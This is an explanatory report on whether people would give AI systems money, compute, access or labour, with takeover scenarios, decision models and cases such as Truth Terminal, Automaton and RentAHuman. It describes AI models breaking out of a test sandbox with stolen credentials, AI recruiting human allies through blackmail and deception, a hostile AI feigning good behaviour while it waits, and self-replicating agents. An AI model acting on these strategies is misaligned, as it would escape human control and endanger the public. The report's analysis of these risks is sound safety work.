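# Would people help AI systems gain harmful capabilities? Private gain, cost pressure and the evidence on firms replacing workers with AI

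## What would it mean for people to help an AI system gain harmful capabilities?

People assist an AI system when they supply it with computing power, money, access or labour that extends what it can do. Most assistance is ordinary commerce. Companies rent servers to run AI models and connect those models to their email, databases and sometimes bank accounts. This matters to AI safety because some arguments about humans losing control of AI assume that people would keep assisting a dangerous system as long as they profited. In one recurring scenario, an AI system recruits human allies who rent servers and property for it under their own names.

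Such arguments involve two groups. Private helpers are individuals who might assist an AI system for pay, profit or conviction, while firms adopt AI because it costs less than staff. A man who keeps a runaway AI system on a rented server and an insurance company that automates its claims desk know different things, answer to different people and stand to gain in different ways, so a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

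### Basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running software, sending messages or making payments. For example, a system that notices stock is low, picks a supplier, places the order and pays the invoice is acting as an agent, but a chatbot that drafts a letter to the supplier is not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts advised on, adds that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight".

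*Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems. It usually means specialised chips in a data centre, and whoever controls the account there can normally switch the system off.

*Access* is permission to use accounts, data, tools, networks or physical equipment. A customer service agent that can read order histories can tell a caller where a parcel is. If it is also connected to the payment system, it can issue refunds. Bengio and colleagues use "access" more narrowly, for the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. They use "permissions" for its authorisation to take particular actions, such as opening an account.

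A *harmful capability* is an ability that could cause serious, large-scale harm if used. An example is the ability to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software, even if nobody ever uses it. The term also covers the ability to operate and grow outside human control, though official definitions of losing control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A model that its developer could not reliably shut down for a day would meet the European definition, but that alone would not be enough to meet the stricter one.

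*Rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and operators and is outside their control. A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether both conditions hold. OpenAI had set some of its models to practise hacking in a "highly isolated" test environment with reduced safeguards. The models reached the internet and used stolen login details to break into machines belonging to Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, apparently to get information they needed for the task. OpenAI blamed rogue models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagreed. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he blamed very lax security and said the agents had behaved as they had been trained to.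 The models clearly left the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in, but it is still disputed whether they acted against OpenAI's intentions or followed its instructions too far.

The evaluation organisation METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a related term, "rogue deployment", as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". This wording fits poorly when a person willingly helps the agents, because the helper knows about them and has agreed to them. In such cases, the relevant knowledge and permission are those of the developer and the operator.

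### The four things a person can supply

Compute gives an AI system somewhere to run. If somebody else rents hardware for a copy of a model, that copy can keep running after the developer shuts down the model on its own machines. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technologies, described to ABC News a system that arranges to run on an outside provider's chips, where the people paying the bill may not know it is there. A person with a passport and a credit card can pass the identity checks for cloud computing accounts, which models could not do reliably as of February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. Extra compute also makes the same model more capable, because it can use more intermediate steps to solve complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

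Money buys the other three inputs, and a human who supplies it also provides a legal person to hold it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, describes a corporation that puts AI agents to work and has to reward them by letting them use some of its resources, since these "employees" would have "no legal identity for holding money". Cryptocurrency is a partial workaround, and Aguirre named Bitcoin as one thing an escaped system might look for. The amount a helper must put in could be small, because a *self-sustaining agent*, an AI agent meant to earn enough to pay for its own compute, would need only starting money if it worked as intended.

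If people give an AI system access, it does not have to break in. The models that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, but an employee could give a system valid ones. Some employees of AI developers could also copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour and that it needs in order to run anywhere else. Firms grant access openly and on a large scale, because an agent that cannot reach the accounts or the code is of little use to them.

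Labour means doing tasks that an AI system cannot do through a network connection, such as signing a lease in person, attending a meeting, carrying a package or working at a laboratory bench. A human helper can also represent the system when the other party expects to deal with a person.

An AI system might steal or earn some of these things without a helper, so how much any one helper contributes depends on what the system could have obtained without that helper.

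### Four kinds of helper

The *knowing accomplice* understands that the other party is an AI system, understands the risks, and helps. An example would be an engineer who smuggles out a model's weights in return for a share of its future earnings. Bengio and colleagues mention other possible motives: malice, the belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment strong enough that a user wants a system's restrictions lifted for ethical reasons. They say nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether people who have them could act on them.

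A *sponsor* provides money or compute in the hope of profit. For example, a sponsor might fund a trading agent, let it choose its own servers and take a cut of the gains. Sponsors know they are backing an AI system but may not have considered that it could gain harmful capabilities, so they count as *knowing helpers* only if they understand that risk.

The *unwitting contractor* does a job without knowing that an AI system, or a person hiding behind one, has ordered it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent plans an illegal pyramid scheme, draws up its accounting structure and hires people on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. The freelancers register a company, arrange the financing and organise the physical meetings. The user later discovers a crime that nobody asked for. The freelancers had carried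 out parts of it, but their tasks had looked like routine business services.

A firm may also help an AI system by adopting it to save money. Using AI for work that people did, or that the firm would have paid people to do, is called *substitution*. Those involved need not think of this as helping an AI system, but the firm supplies compute and access on a scale no individual could match. If the system later does damage, much of the harm may be an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than those who chose to adopt the system. Bengio and colleagues note that deployers can come under pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as tight limits on what an agent may do, when those safeguards are slow or expensive to build.

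### How assistance differs from misuse

When people help an AI system gain harmful capabilities, they leave it able to do more than before. Their own purpose may be innocent, such as earning money to pay the rent. In ordinary misuse, by contrast, a person uses AI for a harmful purpose. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write deceptive emails is misusing it, but the chatbot is no more capable afterwards.

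Some cases are borderline. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses short stories about a man named Henry who hacks into a bank after talking to an AI system. In one version, the system instructs Henry to raise money by infiltrating accounts there. In another, it tells him only to "generate money quickly", and the hacking is Henry's idea. In both, it emerges at the trial that the system intended to fund a political campaign of its own. Both versions describe assistance because the money is for the system's project. If Henry had wanted the money for himself and asked the system how to break in, that would be plain misuse.

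The freelancers in the pyramid scheme show that workers cannot always tell whether they are helping an AI system or a person who is using one. If the user had asked for a pyramid scheme, the freelancers would have received the same orders and done the same work, but they would have been helping a human criminal who used AI as a go-between. Standard classifications do not settle such cases either. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under "malfunctions", separately from "malicious use", yet their discussion of it includes people who deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control.

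### The argument as a chain

The claim that people would help an AI system gain harmful capabilities can be divided into five smaller claims. The first and last are mainly about the AI system. The middle three are about people, and they differ for private helpers and firms.

| Link | Private helper | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system lacks something | Outside compute, funds, a legal name, a physical presence | Access to the firm's systems and equipment |
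| A person can supply it | From savings, working hours or a position of trust | By deciding to deploy the system |
| Supplying it pays that person | A fee, a share of profits, or a reward other than money | A lower wage bill |
| Barriers fail to stop it | Identity checks, criminal law, an employer's security, conscience | *Organisational barriers*: rules, reviews, approvals, divided duties, refusals by staff |
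| The result is a harmful capability | The system runs or grows beyond its developer's reach | The system holds access that it can use for serious harm |

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made a broader argument of this kind. It has six premises, including one about strong incentives to deploy powerful systems, and he judged each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The five links here need to be judged the same way. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance of holding. The links must also hold for the same helper. Proof that firms save money with AI and proof that a lone accomplice can get past an identity check do not combine into a complete chain for either the firm or the accomplice.

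Tests of AI systems working without help show what they lack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, split self-replication into separate tasks and tested two models on them. Bengio and colleagues report that both did well at tasks related to obtaining compute and unevenly at the rest. Newer models have long since overtaken these two, and results of this kind go out of date quickly. METR judged that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. Finding out whether a person can fill such gaps also requires recorded cases of people handing money, compute or labour to AI agents, and comparisons of what a system achieves with and without that help.

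Studying the role of payment requires different data for private helpers and for firms. For private helpers, researchers need to know what they earned or expected to earn, and what they knew at the time. An average can mislead, because a system that approaches many people may need only one to agree. If one person in a thousand would accept, and each decides independently, asking a thousand people gives about a 63% chance of at least one acceptance. For firms, researchers need the price of AI compared with the price of a worker, along with hiring and payroll figures. They often sort those figures by *AI exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that they observe it doing. Such figures are evidence about the motive to adopt AI in general. Learning whether the same motive would extend to a dangerous system requires studying firms that knew of a risk and had to weigh it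 against the savings.

Barriers are hard to study because a refusal tends to leave less evidence than an accident. For private helpers, prosecutions and counts of rejected account applications would help. For firms, useful evidence would include audits, records of deployments that a reviewer blocked or delayed, and accounts from staff who objected.

The hardest link to test directly is whether all this would lead to a harmful capability, because the severe outcomes in question have not happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available evidence, found "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios, and recommended continued monitoring of the component abilities that would make them possible. For assistance, the most telling observation would be of a system that could not do something dangerous, then could after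 a person supplied a missing input.

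## Why might someone help an AI system for their own gain?

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In 2022 he gave a detailed version of the scenario in which AI systems recruit human allies to rent servers for them.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He is a member of its technical staff and works on its safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that he is married to Anthropic's president and is not a neutral judge of the company. He made the argument about human allies before he joined.

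### Allies who rent the servers

Karnofsky assumes, without defending this in the essay, that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and he asks whether they could succeed. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would still be vulnerable, because most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack or cut off if they noticed the plan. The AI systems would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and make plans without anyone shutting them down.

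In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems can get a headquarters by recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or promises. Some of the promises could be sincere, because the AI systems expect to end up in charge and intend to treat their allies better when they do. They give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property. Because the servers and property are officially in human hands, the authorities may struggle to notice the danger or respond to it. The AI systems can then use the headquarters to earn money, buy more computing power and recruit more allies. Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems might threaten people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems.

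The plan does not require millions of copies at the start. If people deliberately ran only a few human-level systems, plenty of computing power would be left over for anyone to rent. A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few allies and start earning money. From the outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies.

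Karnofsky calls all this speculative, and recruiting allies is only one of the routes he describes. AI systems might instead take over a company's servers from the inside while appearing to do their normal work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that a hostile AI system's best strategy might be to behave perfectly and wait, because people would keep putting it in charge of more things. Such a system wouldn't need to bribe anyone, so recruiting allies makes more sense for one that has already escaped or expects its developer to shut it down soon.

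He also doubts that an AI system could talk strangers into anything. He pointed out that political campaigns spend huge sums trying to change people's votes, and researchers rarely find large effects. He is "very worried", however, about AI companions, which could form relationships with people and then call on them as allies. Paying people avoids much of the difficulty that campaigns face, because someone can rent out a server for a good price without changing their opinions.

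### A helper who does not know who is asking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives a shorter version of the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines an AI system that gets internet access and needs someone to carry out a physical task. The system bribes or persuades a person who has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level). The person does the task, which gives the system the means to act without human help.

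Karnofsky's allies might run a business for months and would have many chances to work out who they were dealing with. Yudkowsky's helper does only one job. The system does not have to win that person's loyalty or share its plans, and the person sees no danger to weigh against the fee.

The law may not deter such helpers either, since a penalty can only deter people who realise they might incur it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that people who carry out part of a crime for an AI agent may escape liability if they do not know about the crime or mistakenly believe that none will take place. Lawyers call such a person an "innocent agent".

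### Weighing the gain against the risk

People who do know that they are helping a dangerous AI system have more to consider. A simple rule describes what they would do if they cared only about themselves. They help if

*b* > *pF* + *qsH*

The table lists each symbol with its meaning and value. The values were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
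|---|---|---|
| *b* | The helper's gain | $50,000 |
| *p* | Chance that the authorities catch the helper | 5% |
| *F* | Penalty if they do, including anything the helper would pay to avoid, such as prison | $200,000 |
| *q* | Chance that this person's help leads to the harm | 1 in 100,000 |
| *H* | Total harm to everyone | $1 trillion |
| *s* | The helper's share of that harm | 1 in 8 billion |

Helping causes a net expected loss to society as a whole if *qH* is greater than *b*. Here, *qH* is $10 million, 200 times the helper's gain of $50,000. Almost all of that harm is an externality, since the helper's own share is about an eighth of a cent. The expected penalty is $10,000 (5% of $200,000), so the helper expects to come out about $40,000 ahead.

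A higher penalty alone would deter this person only if it exceeded $1 million, because 5% of $1 million is $50,000. If the penalty stayed at $200,000, the authorities would have to catch more than a quarter of helpers to deter this person.

A disaster could kill the helper too, but a small chance of this adds little to the helper's costs. If the helper values their own life at $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it adds only $100. The gap between private and social cost is even wider if the disaster kills everyone. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $800 billion, of which the helper still counts only $100.

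An AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people as a group have a strong reason to stop anyone from helping with one. One natural objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people would therefore unite against a takeover, but each person deciding alone has a much weaker reason to do so.

The result depends heavily on what the helper believes *q* to be. At a chance of 1 in 250, the risk to the helper's own life would cost $40,000, enough to wipe out the profit, so a selfish person who believed the risk was that high would refuse. For a larger prize, some people might accept far worse odds. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some people in the AI race would probably accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time. For someone who values their own life at $10 million, that risk costs $1 million, while a 10% chance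 of $1 billion is worth $100 million. He was talking about the people competing to build advanced AI, who stand to gain far more than someone who rents out a server.

The same calculation can include threats and promises. A threat makes refusing worse for the person. A promise of good treatment under AI rule has value only if the AI systems win, so its value depends on how likely that seems. If the chance looks like 1 in 100,000, a promise worth $10 million adds just $100 to *b*, and the AI system would do better to offer cash. The promise is worth far more to someone who thinks the AI systems will probably win whatever anyone does. That person may also believe that their own help makes little difference to the outcome, so *q* is small again. Such promises would therefore work best once the AI systems already seemed to be winning.

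The weakest part of the rule is its assumption that helpers care only about themselves. In the example, even a little concern for others would reverse the decision. The expected harm to everyone else is $10 million, so a helper who valued each dollar of that harm at half a cent would add $50,000 to the costs and turn the offer down. But the helper would have to know roughly how large the harm could be, believe that the risk is real and take a 1 in 100,000 chance seriously. Someone who isn't especially selfish could easily fail to do any one of these.

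### One willing person among many

An AI system can make the same offer to a lot of people. Suppose that 50,000 people could supply what it needs and that each would agree with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of them agrees is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000

which is about 99%. On average, five people would say yes. A population in which 99.99% of people refuse would still almost certainly produce a helper.

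The formula assumes that people decide independently, so knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. In practice, the same news story or change in the law could affect everyone at once. For example, a public warning might put everybody off half the time, while the other half of the time each person agrees with a probability of 2 in 10,000. Average willingness is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of finding at least one helper drops from 99% to about 50%.

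Each person a system approaches could also report the offer. If 1 in 1,000 would go to the police, ten people would report the offer for every one who would help. A system that approached people one at a time would have about a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before somebody reported it. The protection this gives depends on whether the police believe the report and can trace the offer. It offers little protection in Yudkowsky's scenario, because people who think they have received an ordinary job offer would see no reason to report it.

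*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a closely related problem in which nobody is selfish. Any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but each makes some random error in judging this. The action goes ahead if a single member judges it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. This problem is the *unilateralist's curse*.

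The formula is the same as before, but the probability is now the chance that a given person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is worthwhile. With only four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%. This calculation also assumes independent errors.

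"The Unilateralist's Curse" includes the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia among its historical examples. Many people could have introduced them, but a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin misjudged the risk, and he also had something to gain from the hunting. A person deciding whether to help an AI system could likewise misjudge the risk and be swayed by personal gain. The unilateralist's curse requires an honest mistake, but a selfish helper might go ahead even after judging the danger correctly.

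Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold themselves to a stricter standard, for example by deferring to a majority vote or by acting only when the benefits look clearly larger than the harms. This could restrain someone who helps an AI system because they sincerely believe it will do good, but it gives someone who only wants the fee no reason to refuse.

They also admit it is unclear whether history would have gone better if everyone had followed their advice, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later reply, takes up this point. The point is a reasonable objection to a general rule against acting alone, but a much weaker objection to stopping people from helping an AI system that they have good reason to think is dangerous. It also does not change the odds that at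 least one person in a large group will help.

### Do people actually behave like this?

People often turn down money they could safely take. The best illustration among studies involving AI is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the paper.

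In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Participants faced no fine for lying. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% told the truth, although under the selfish rule everyone should have claimed ten sixes.

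The results changed when people handed the reporting over to a computer program. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of several ways of instructing it:

| How participants gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
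| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment, with 597 people, required everyone outside the self-reporting group to use the program. A second, with 801 people, made the program optional. About half of those with a choice used it, and their results were very similar to those in the first experiment.

The researchers attribute this to the moral cost of cheating, since people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who types "report six every time" knows exactly what they are doing, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the dishonest part to the machine. In the decision rule, the moral cost would be an additional cost, *m*, on the right-hand side, and it would shrink when the instructions are vague.

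The vagueness affected cheating more than the use of a machine did. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, they were not significantly more likely to ask an AI model to cheat than to ask a human. In a second task, about paying tax, the difference was small. On average, participants intended the AI model to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

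In another part of the research, the researchers recruited 975 people for a role closer to that of a hired helper, carrying out other participants' written instructions in the die-roll task. They could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents by reporting what the other person wanted. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they complied 26% of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, complied with 93% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task.

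Most people, then, refused to cheat on someone else's behalf, even though refusing could cost them money. This counts against the idea that anyone will do anything for pay. The result is less reassuring if an AI system needs only one helper, because a large minority agreed to cheat for less than a dollar.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many people would help a dangerous AI system. The AI in the experiments was a tool that served the participant's own interests, so the cheating was minor misuse of an AI rather than assistance to one. The sums were also tiny. That 95% of people passed up an extra 25 cents shows only that their moral cost was higher than 25 cents, whereas in the worked example it would have to be higher than $40,000. But misreporting a die roll hurts almost nobody, and people might feel far more strongly about helping a system that could kill them and their families.

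The finding about vague instructions is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people excuse their own behaviour. Someone who would refuse to "hide an escaped AI system" might agree to "keep this server running and don't ask what it's for". An AI system looking for helpers, or a person acting on its behalf, could word requests this way.

A direct experiment would reverse the roles by having an AI system make the offer. The researchers would vary the payment, the stated danger and whether participants knew who was asking. The danger would be the hardest part to get right, because few participants would believe that a university had let them take part in something that might cause a disaster. The researchers might therefore learn little from their answers about what they would do if the risk were real.

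## Have people already given AI agents money, computing power or labour?

People have been giving money, servers and working time to AI agents since at least 2024, often in public. Nobody experimentally varied the payment or the danger, but these people were spending their own money and time. In many cases a person held the agent's wallet or could switch the agent off, so the gift may in effect have gone to that person rather than to the agent.

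### Money: Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes and philosophical musings on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. He started from Llama 70b, an openly available language model, and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude.

In mid-2024 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began chatting with the bot. According to DL News, the bot posted that it could use money for a "CPU to call my own", more training, financial security and a token of appreciation for its creator. On 9 July Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted. He later called this a no-strings-attached personal research grant to both the bot and Ayrey.

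In practice the money went to Ayrey. He had created the bitcoin wallet, and he checked the bot's posts for "isms and infohazards" before they appeared, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. He could also change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin — it endorsed GOAT* concludes that Andreessen knew he was funding a human and that both men exaggerated the bot's independence. a16z's *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* supports this reading by listing Ayrey among the grant recipients for his work on "semi-autonomous agents".

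In October 2024 somebody launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) inspired by the bot's posts. In *Truth Terminal* (2024), Horowitz and Andreessen credit an anonymous developer. Ayrey also said that neither he nor the bot had created the coin, although many people believed that the bot had done so with Andreessen's money. The bot promoted the coin, without prompting from Ayrey according to The Information, and GOAT's total value passed $500 million within ten days. Ayrey approved each post, as Blockworks pointed out, so he could have stopped the promotion.

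Strangers then sent the bot other memecoins. By January 2025 its wallets held more than 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper, as Vasileva reported in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. She writes that people sent them "for exposure", because a famous wallet drew attention to whatever it held. The $43 million is therefore weak evidence of generosity. Someone who invents a coin can give away millions of units at almost no cost, and selling large amounts of these coins would have destroyed their price. Andreessen's $50,000 was worth much less on paper, but he could have spent it on something else.

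Ayrey announced in January 2025 that he had set up a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. He also assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to act as its agents and advocates, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*. He called the arrangement a temporary form of guardianship. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation had enough money to hire staff, award grants and buy AI chips, and Ayrey planned to support the bot's "self-improvement". Donations could therefore have bought computing power for the bot, but only if the people running the foundation agreed.

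Ayrey gave the bot far more time than anyone else did, and money doesn't seem to have been his original reason. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". It had also told him it felt sad when he turned it off. This is some evidence that an AI system can get help without paying. But Ayrey chose which of the model's replies to keep and develop, so he had partly shaped the personality that persuaded him. He warned in the same interview that people who feel a chatbot has a soul are "speaking to a mirror of sorts".

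By 12 August 2026, GOAT's price had fallen about 99% from its peak and its total value was about $14 million, according to the price tracker Delta's *Goatseus Maximus*. The bot still posts on X, and Ayrey still decides which replies go out, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*.

### Compute: agents that must pay for their own servers

Conway Research's founder, Sigil Wen, wanted to remove the human from this arrangement. In February 2026 he released Automaton, free software for running self-sustaining agents. The project's introductory page, Conway Research's *automaton*, describes such an agent as self-improving and self-replicating, with "no human operator required", and says that if the agent cannot pay, "it stops existing".

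When someone starts an automaton, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and runs an initial instruction. The agent then repeatedly decides what to do, acts and looks at the result, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. The agent can run programs, register web domains and pay for the servers and AI models it uses. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, so it does not need a bank account.

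Wen's stated motive is technical ambition. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he argues that login screens and access keys were made for humans, and he sees payments without human approval as the missing piece for AI autonomy. He also supplied compute, saying in an update on the project's page that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, his company's hosting service, so that there were "more homes for automatons". He presumably stands to gain if the automatons become paying customers. He invited other programmers to contribute improvements, and about three months after the project was created, more than 4,500 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Starring a project is free and works like bookmarking it, so the stars show interest in the idea but not willingness to pay for it.

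An agent of this kind survives only if it earns enough. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and *C* is its total running cost over the same period. The cost includes the AI model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts.

They cite one builder's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain conditions. Running it for a week at that price would cost $168, so $200 in revenue would leave $32 to cover any costs the hourly price excludes. The figures come from different systems, but they suggest that a cheap agent could come close to breaking even on simple work. One good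 week is weak evidence of lasting income, since websites can suspend an account or stop paying for such posts.

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system that pays its way and can also copy itself and adapt. They divide the route to it into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools over many steps, with accounts and compute from a sponsor | End the program or cancel its credentials |
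| 2 | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also change its own strategies, tools and code | Hard for any one company or authority acting alone |

At level 3, survival depends on how fast the agents start new copies compared with how fast hosting companies remove them. Suppose that 1,000 copies are running, that hosting companies remove 10% of them each day, and that each copy starts a new one every five days on average. The group loses 100 copies a day and gains 200. To grow like this, the agents would have to do more than break even, because they would also need money to rent servers for the new copies.

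Automaton aims for the top level. In April 2026, two months after its release, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods, and referred to the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. Part of their evidence was a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Stronger models have appeared since, so that result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Their concern that agents depend on a single source of income may stay relevant for longer. Most agents that hold cryptocurrency make money by issuing memecoins, and GOAT's history shows how quickly that market can collapse.

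Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as a partial example and describe it as managing its own cryptocurrency wallet. But ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reported that Ayrey, the bot's creator, had publicly said he managed the wallet. A bot whose creator holds its money and approves its posts belongs at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale.

A developer who wants to profit from AI agents has a reason to keep some control over them. If all copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer, the developer collects the earnings and can stop the copies from operating by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues also describe a "taxation" model, in which each copy keeps a private wallet for its own costs and sends part of any surplus to the developer. The developer still makes money but can't cut off the copies' operating funds. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before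 fully independent agents do, because both pay the developer.

Qu and colleagues argue that more independent agents could eventually be more profitable, since an agent that can move between hosting companies loses less when one of them suspends its account. They add that some people may release independent agents purely as an experiment. A builder might also plan for agents to recruit human helpers. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die* describes a trading agent whose software, memory and private keys are erased if it runs out of money. The design allows the agent to hire freelancers for tasks "requiring identity verification" if it becomes rich enough, but this doesn't show that it ever hired anyone.

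### Labour: RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a marketplace that advertises human workers to AI agents. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched it with his co-founder Patricia Tani in early February 2026. An agent can search workers' profiles by skill, place and price, then contact someone directly or post a task for people to apply to. A task could be checking that a shop exists at a given address or holding up a street sign for a photo. Workers get paid in cryptocurrency after finishing a job, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

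The company claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and more than 776,000 by July 2026, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026). But when the site was claiming 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, as Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human*. The German newspaper *Die Zeit* later found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles, according to a summary by the software vendor Artificial Studio (2026). If the summary is accurate, the fake profiles would equal roughly three-quarters of the 539,000 workers the company had claimed in February.

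The best data on the tasks come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which covers all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. The typical pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks had places for hundreds of workers, bringing the total to 12,049 places. Employers had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. The paper gives two conflicting totals for filled places, both below 3% of the places available. The data come from a single day on a new site, so they cannot rule out completed work that had already disappeared from view.

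People did want the work, and the median task had attracted 29 applications. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing in two days. Employers could sometimes get labour for free by asking applicants to do the task as part of applying.

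It is harder to establish how often an AI system was the employer. About a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software, and some accounts posted new ones less than a minute apart. But people can use those channels too, and two-thirds of the tasks came through the ordinary website. heise online's *Rent a human* describes some nonsense tasks as probably meant to fuel the hype around AI agents, which suggests that some employers wanted publicity more than the finished job.

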